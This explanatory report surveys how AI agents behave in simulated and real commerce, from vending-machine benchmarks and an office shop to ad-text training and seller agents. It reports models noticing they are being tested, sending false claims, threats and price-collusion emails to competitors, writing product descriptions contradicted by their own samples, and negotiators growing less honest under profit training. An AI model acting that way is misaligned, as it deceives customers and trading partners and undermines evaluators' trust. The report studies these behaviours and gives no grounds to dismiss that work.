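Some models also recognize that the customers aren't real. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. It suspected that complaints and failing suppliers were part of a test. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Fable cautiously placed orders too small for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods, though Andon Labs attributes only part of its poor result to this caution.

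According to a summary of a talk by Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), the test may show how a model would treat a real customer, or only how it behaves when it believes that nobody can be harmed.

### A real shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and called the shopkeeper Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* describes much the same job as in the simulation, and the prompt again told the model to make a profit from popular products. But customers could also write to Claudius on Slack, the office messaging service.

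Customers haggled with Claudius, which gave discount codes to people who asked and gave some products away. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them at a loss. The shop lost money at first. In another AI-run shop, which started with $1,000, the model ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

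A demand equation includes none of this. Its customers buy more or less of what is on the shelf, but they never ask for other products, claim to deserve a lower price, or tell a colleague that the shopkeeper gives in easily. A simulated year can therefore test whether a model finds a good price, but not whether it keeps to that price when customers ask for a lower one.

For the second phase, the companies added an AI "chief executive", Seymour, to supervise Claudius. Anthropic reports that the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. The business began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been despite Seymour. A second model from the same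 family may be no better at refusing people than the first.

The simulation correctly suggested that models could handle routine ordering and selling but would make strange mistakes over long periods. It was misleading about how they would treat customers. Real customers got hundreds of concessions, while many models in the later simulations refused to pay refunds they owed. The comparison is rough because the simulated results come mostly from newer models with a stricter instruction to maximise profit. The office customers were also unusual, and many presumably enjoyed finding out what an AI shopkeeper would agree to.

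Andon Labs has since moved much of its testing into the real world. By August 2025 it had seven machines with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The company also used what it learned from the real machines to add dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2.

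Another difference is that the simulated machine always has simulated people walking past it, so a model that earns $15,000 there hasn't shown that it can attract customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and have to find real customers for them. The fifteen businesses listed on its page had made twelve sales in total, and all had lost money, about $2,700 altogether. Some may be very new, so these figures could improve.

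### Thousands of emails between competing models

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the simulation, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, pay and supply one another. In August 2026, Li, Acquisti and colleagues analysed 2,583 of these emails in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. The emails came from 20 simulated years. Four models usually competed in each year, and 13 took part overall. The models had instructions to run their businesses profitably, which neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion.

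The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide up the market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails with the models' names hidden. A program then checked claims, such as those about payments and stock, against the simulation's records, so most findings of falsehood didn't depend on a language model's opinion. A third step checked the sender's reasoning for signs of intent.

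They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, with a plausible range from 8.9% to 16.6%. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. Judges from two other companies gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion.

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The senders' reasoning was available for 218 misaligned emails and explicitly confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33. The true number may be higher, because the researchers saw summaries of the reasoning and a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. A lack of information doesn't fully explain the false claims, though. The models made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked in their bank records, and in 73% of those cases they had read the records within the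 previous simulated day.

A business that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. If the usual rate were 12%, that would raise it to about 18%. Low stock was associated with 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, but this result was weaker when the other two judges classified the emails. Contrary to what the researchers expected, misaligned emails became less common over time. The odds fell by about 10% every 30 days, or by about three quarters over a year.

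These are correlations, and a shared situation such as a price war might cause both sides to behave badly. The link between received and sent emails still matters for testing, because a model may look honest when its simulated trading partners are honest and behave worse when they aren't. Better models weren't consistently more or less honest, so a high profit doesn't indicate whether a model behaved honestly.

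### When the customer is an AI agent

El and Zou, who trained models to write sales pitches for simulated customers, argue that the gap between simulated and real people will matter less if AI agents do people's shopping. A simulated customer would then be much like the actual customer, since both would be language models. Companies have begun to offer personal agents that can buy things for their users.

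In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied a market where both sides were AI agents. The items for sale were real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. The researchers first ran every program on 30 Amazon products or Instagram accounts to find out which of 360 questions the program could answer. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, then acted as buyers and picked a program for each question after reading only short descriptions.

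Each program had a seller agent that could rewrite the program's description after every round. The seller saw a real sample of the program's output, all the competing descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each program. Its only instruction was to get chosen more often. The researchers repeated the experiment with five models as sellers.

All five models added claims to their descriptions, including some about information the programs usually failed to return. With four, buyers still got their answers about as often as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most successful descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the programs apart and often picked the first one listed.

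| Questions answered | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose at random | 28% | 35% |
| Buyers read the vendors' original descriptions | 89% | 77% |
| Buyers read the Gemini sellers' final descriptions | about 30% | 40% |
| Buyers always choose a suitable program | 98% | 94% |

The final Amazon descriptions from the Gemini sellers contained an average of 4.7 claims that their own sample contradicted, out of 12 possible kinds of information. No other model averaged more than 0.8. The buyers saw no prices, reviews or vendor names, and they had no memory of earlier choices, so they couldn't learn from a bad purchase. Real shopping agents would often have more information.

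The experiment supports part of El and Zou's argument. The buyers were real AI products making the kind of choice they make for their users, so the sellers' success with them was real and did not depend on predicting how people would react. But that success was bad for the users, and removing the gap between simulation and market did not prevent this.

Training had a similar effect in bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models negotiate over goods such as rice and soap. In one conversation, a seller who could accept $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. Models that knew the other side's limit often misled their opponents about their own, but this brought no visible benefit. They got worse deals than their less informed opponents, partly because they opened with softer offers. But training an 8-billion-parameter model to maximise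 its own profit made it both a better negotiator and less honest.

### What still separates a simulated buyer from an actual one

A seller has to guess which model a customer's agent runs on. GPT-4o-mini judged El and Zou's sales pitches, but another company's model may have different preferences. Suppose a phrase raises a pitch's chance of winning from 50% to 70% with one buyer model and lowers it to 45% with all others. The phrase increases sales overall if that model makes more than 20% of the purchases, because the 20-point gain is four times the 5-point loss. If a few shopping agents become popular, exploiting one model's quirks could be more profitable than exploiting any single person's quirks is today.

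A shopping agent's choices also depend on its user's instructions. An agent told to find the cheapest phone case that fits will ignore most of a sales pitch, and one told to avoid a certain brand will reject it however good the pitch is. A simulated buyer given a biography and asked to pick a favourite has a different task. A seller can run its simulation on the same model as a shopping agent much more easily than it can reproduce the private requests of the agent's users.

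Developers also update their agents, sometimes because sellers have found a way to exploit them. A new version may check reviews or ignore words like "premium", and the seller's training would then be out of date. People's tastes change too, but not all at once.

Finally, when an AI agent chooses a phone case, a person still pays for it and has to use it, so the agent's choice is only an early sign of whether the sale was a good one. A seller trained only on agents' choices has the same incentive to make up the claim that the case is silicone as a seller trained on simulated people.

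### A penalty based on complaints

Marketplaces could try to make false claims unprofitable. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested one rule in a simulated market where language models wrote the product listings. When these sellers faced competition, between 63% and 80% of listings contained invented features even though the prompt told them to be honest. The marketplace can't inspect every product, so the rule relies on customer complaints:

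penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the share of customers who complain, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. Some customers complain by mistake, so the rule ignores complaints up to a threshold *τ*. The factor *λ* makes penalties heavier for sellers with good reputations, because Yang and colleagues assume that customers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less often about the same lie.

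Their values were about 0.075 for *τ* and 3.6 for *λ*. With an invented *c* of 0.2, an honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% receives no penalty. If 20% of customers complain, a seller with 4.5 stars out of five loses about half a star, and one with 1.5 stars loses about a quarter. The lower reputation reduces sales but gradually recovers.

With all four seller models, the rule gave better combined results for customers and honest sellers than any alternative the researchers compared. But a seller that lost sales didn't necessarily connect this with its false claims. The researchers therefore added a short note, shown only after a seller's reputation had fallen, in which they asked it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. With the note, sellers invented far fewer features when lying reduced their sales, and the market came close to one where the marketplace had accurate information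 about every product. Explaining the reputation rule in the prompt didn't produce the same kind of self-correction.

The simulation also set how often misled customers complained. In a real market, the rule would do little about claims that buyers never find out are false, such as a claim that a product is organic. An AI agent buying for a user might not complain unless the user tells it something was wrong. The method for setting the threshold also assumes that honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers exaggerate, as they did in this simulation before the penalty, the marketplace could mistake the complaints they cause for ordinary noise.

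## Advertisements trained on recorded clicks and tested on Facebook

Meta has records of how people responded to millions of Facebook ads that differed only in their wording, so it can build a simulated audience from those responses. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues used these records to train a model called AdLlama, then tested it with almost 35,000 advertisers.

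AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool for advertisers. An advertiser writes a text, the model suggests other versions, and the advertiser can use up to five in total. Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that do best.

### Pairs of ads with one difference

Before the tool existed, advertisers could enter several texts of their own for a single ad. Jiang and colleagues collected English texts of this kind that had at least 2,000 views. They paired versions of an ad that had the same image, title and targeting settings, and counted the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the preferred one. This produced about 7 million pairs.

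The reward model gives each text a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted winner:

P(text 1 gets the higher click rate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Two ads with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an ad that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

The researchers also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ordering similar texts. Suppose two texts for a restaurant get click rates of 4.2% and 4.0%, and two for an estate agent get 1.1% and 1.3%. A model that predicts 4.1% for both restaurant texts and 1.2% for both estate agent texts is never off by more than 0.1 percentage points, but it can't tell which text in each pair has the higher click rate. In a pairwise comparison, the kind of business affects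 both texts equally, so the model has to learn from the wording.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs. Noise in the click records limits how high this score can go. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong on about a third of such pairs.

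The pairs also didn't isolate the effect of the text. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes how automated bidding on platforms such as X can send ads from the same campaign to different audiences. If Facebook showed cheerful texts mostly to people who click a lot, the reward model would score cheerful texts too highly.

### Reward, drift and length

Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the ads. Given an advertiser's text *x*, the model writes a version *y*, and training raises the average of:

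*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(*y*)

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, KL measures how far the model π's probabilities for possible texts have drifted from those of a reference model π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The reward model learned from ads written by people, so its scores are less reliable for strange texts. The third term subtracts α for each token, a word or piece of a word, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. If α were 0.01, a text with 50 extra tokens would need a reward score 0.5 higher to offset its length, which corresponds to a predicted 62% chance of beating the shorter text.

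Even with the penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain amount of training, while their scores kept rising. The researchers therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a small comparison by people and a second reward model trained on different data.

### Ten weeks on Facebook

The test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 text variations. The researchers randomly assigned each advertiser a tool that ran on either AdLlama or a comparison model. They then compared the two groups' click rates across all the ads that advertisers created during the test to prompt an immediate response, such as a purchase or sign-up.

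AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two extra clicks per thousand views. Given the standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for the advertisers' earlier click rates and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a difference of 13%. The adjusted figure is probably better, but the adjustment halves the effect, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact number.

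The comparison model started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. It was trained to imitate ads rewritten by a larger Llama model and by contractors, who followed instructions such as "make actionable". The test therefore shows that adding training on clicks improved an AI writing tool, but not that AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

### What advertisers chose to use

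Advertisers could ignore AdLlama's suggestions, edit them or borrow ideas from them, and the 6.7% increase in click rate covers ads with and without AI text. The effect on the texts AdLlama wrote may therefore be larger. If those texts received half of the views and the click rate of the other ads did not change, their click rate would have to be about 13% higher to produce the overall result.

But advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8) for about the same number of ads, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from. The best of four random texts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. If the click rates of an ad's versions had a standard deviation of 10% of their average, a fourth version could add almost 2% to the click rate without any improvement in the writing.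 The test can't separate this effect from that of better texts.

Advertisers also filtered out suggestions they disliked, so the result doesn't show what would happen if Facebook published the model's output directly. The reward model did not account for which texts advertisers would accept.

### Clicks, purchases and truth

Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal for each text. An ad that makes people curious can get more clicks without selling more, and the paper doesn't report sales or measure whether the ads were true. The reward didn't penalise false claims, so a false claim that attracted clicks would have raised the score. Advertisers could reject such a claim, but they also benefit from clicks.

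All five authors were current or former employees of Meta, which sells the advertising. The random assignment makes the comparison more convincing than a company's ordinary sales figures, but outsiders can't check the private data behind it.

### Product titles written by people

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, compare generated text with human writing, which the Facebook test did not do. Most of them worked for Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's shopping sites. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and tested these against the human-written titles for two weeks. A second group of shoppers saw the same titles. A pair of titles got full weight in training if the same title won in both groups, and half weight otherwise.

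The researchers then tested the trained model on a million other products, using 5% of the platform's traffic for two weeks. Its titles had a 4.76% higher click rate than the human ones and beat them on 60.2% of products. A model that was only prompted did 9.83% worse than people, so using AI to write the titles wasn't enough by itself. When the trained model ran on all traffic, clicks rose by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. The paper doesn't explain why the gain was smaller at full scale.

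The number of views mattered here too. Models trained on products with at most 100 views ordered 52.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.6% for those trained on products with more than 500.

### Checking ads against the advertiser's page

*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) measured whether ads were faithful, meaning that the page an ad links to supports its claims. The model writes a description, then revises it after receiving criticism from other language models. The reward adds 2 points for passing the faithfulness check, 1 for including useful knowledge, and 5 times the predicted click rate. An unsupported claim would therefore have to raise the predicted click rate by 40 percentage points to make up for failing the check.

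| Method | Descriptions judged faithful | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples, no click training | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| Baidu's earlier model | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| New model, second-to-last step | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| New model, final text | 87.2% | 12.4% |

Training on clicks can't be the main cause of the unfaithful descriptions, because Gemini produced even more of them without that training. In the new model, removing unsupported claims barely lowered predicted clicks. But the judge used the same instructions as the check in training, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that check. In a printed example about electric pianos, the model removed an unsupported offer of free shipping but kept a limited-time discount that doesn't appear in the printed page information either.

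The new system raised Baidu's advertising revenue by 0.74% (95% interval 0.13% to 1.40%) in a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million ad views. The paper doesn't report what users bought.

### A sales agent judged by revenue

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a test that did measure purchases. Javo, a sales agent for websites, learned from 4.6 million recorded commercial conversations. Part of its training favoured replies that came before a booking or a stated wish to buy over replies that came before the customer left. From May to September 2026, the test randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent running on GPT-5.2, to no agent or, on some sites, to human staff.

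Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Among visitors who wrote to an agent, it raised the rate of purchases, bookings and enquiries by 21.6% compared with GPT-5.2. Returns didn't increase. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. Javo's training included examples of staying within the catalogue, and both agents had a filter for prices and policies.

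The revenue figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, although only 8% of visitors wrote to either agent and everyone else saw the same website. If order sizes stayed the same, that 8% would have to account for about 78% of revenue. The figures also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6% compared with having no agent. Tannenbaum explains neither result. He also runs the company that sells Javo, and he reports no study registration or independent statistical review. The trial addresses the right question but is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

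### Letting people choose the winner

A reward model fitted to clicks can also help choose which texts to test. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used one at Meta to guide an ordinary language model, without training the language model itself. In their main experiment, 5.1 million people received one of 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by AI. The system gradually sent the better-performing versions to more people.

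The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. In two smaller experiments, with 2.7 million and 2.1 million people, the gains were 46.7% and 36.2%. These figures compare the best of many AI texts with the best of a few human ones, which favours AI. The top six emails were all AI-written, but because 40 of the 50 texts were by AI, this would happen about 24% of the time if authorship made no difference. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human email.

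The text the reward model ranked first finished 43rd. Six AI texts beat the best human email, and the reward model ranked five of them in its top 30 but none in its top ten.
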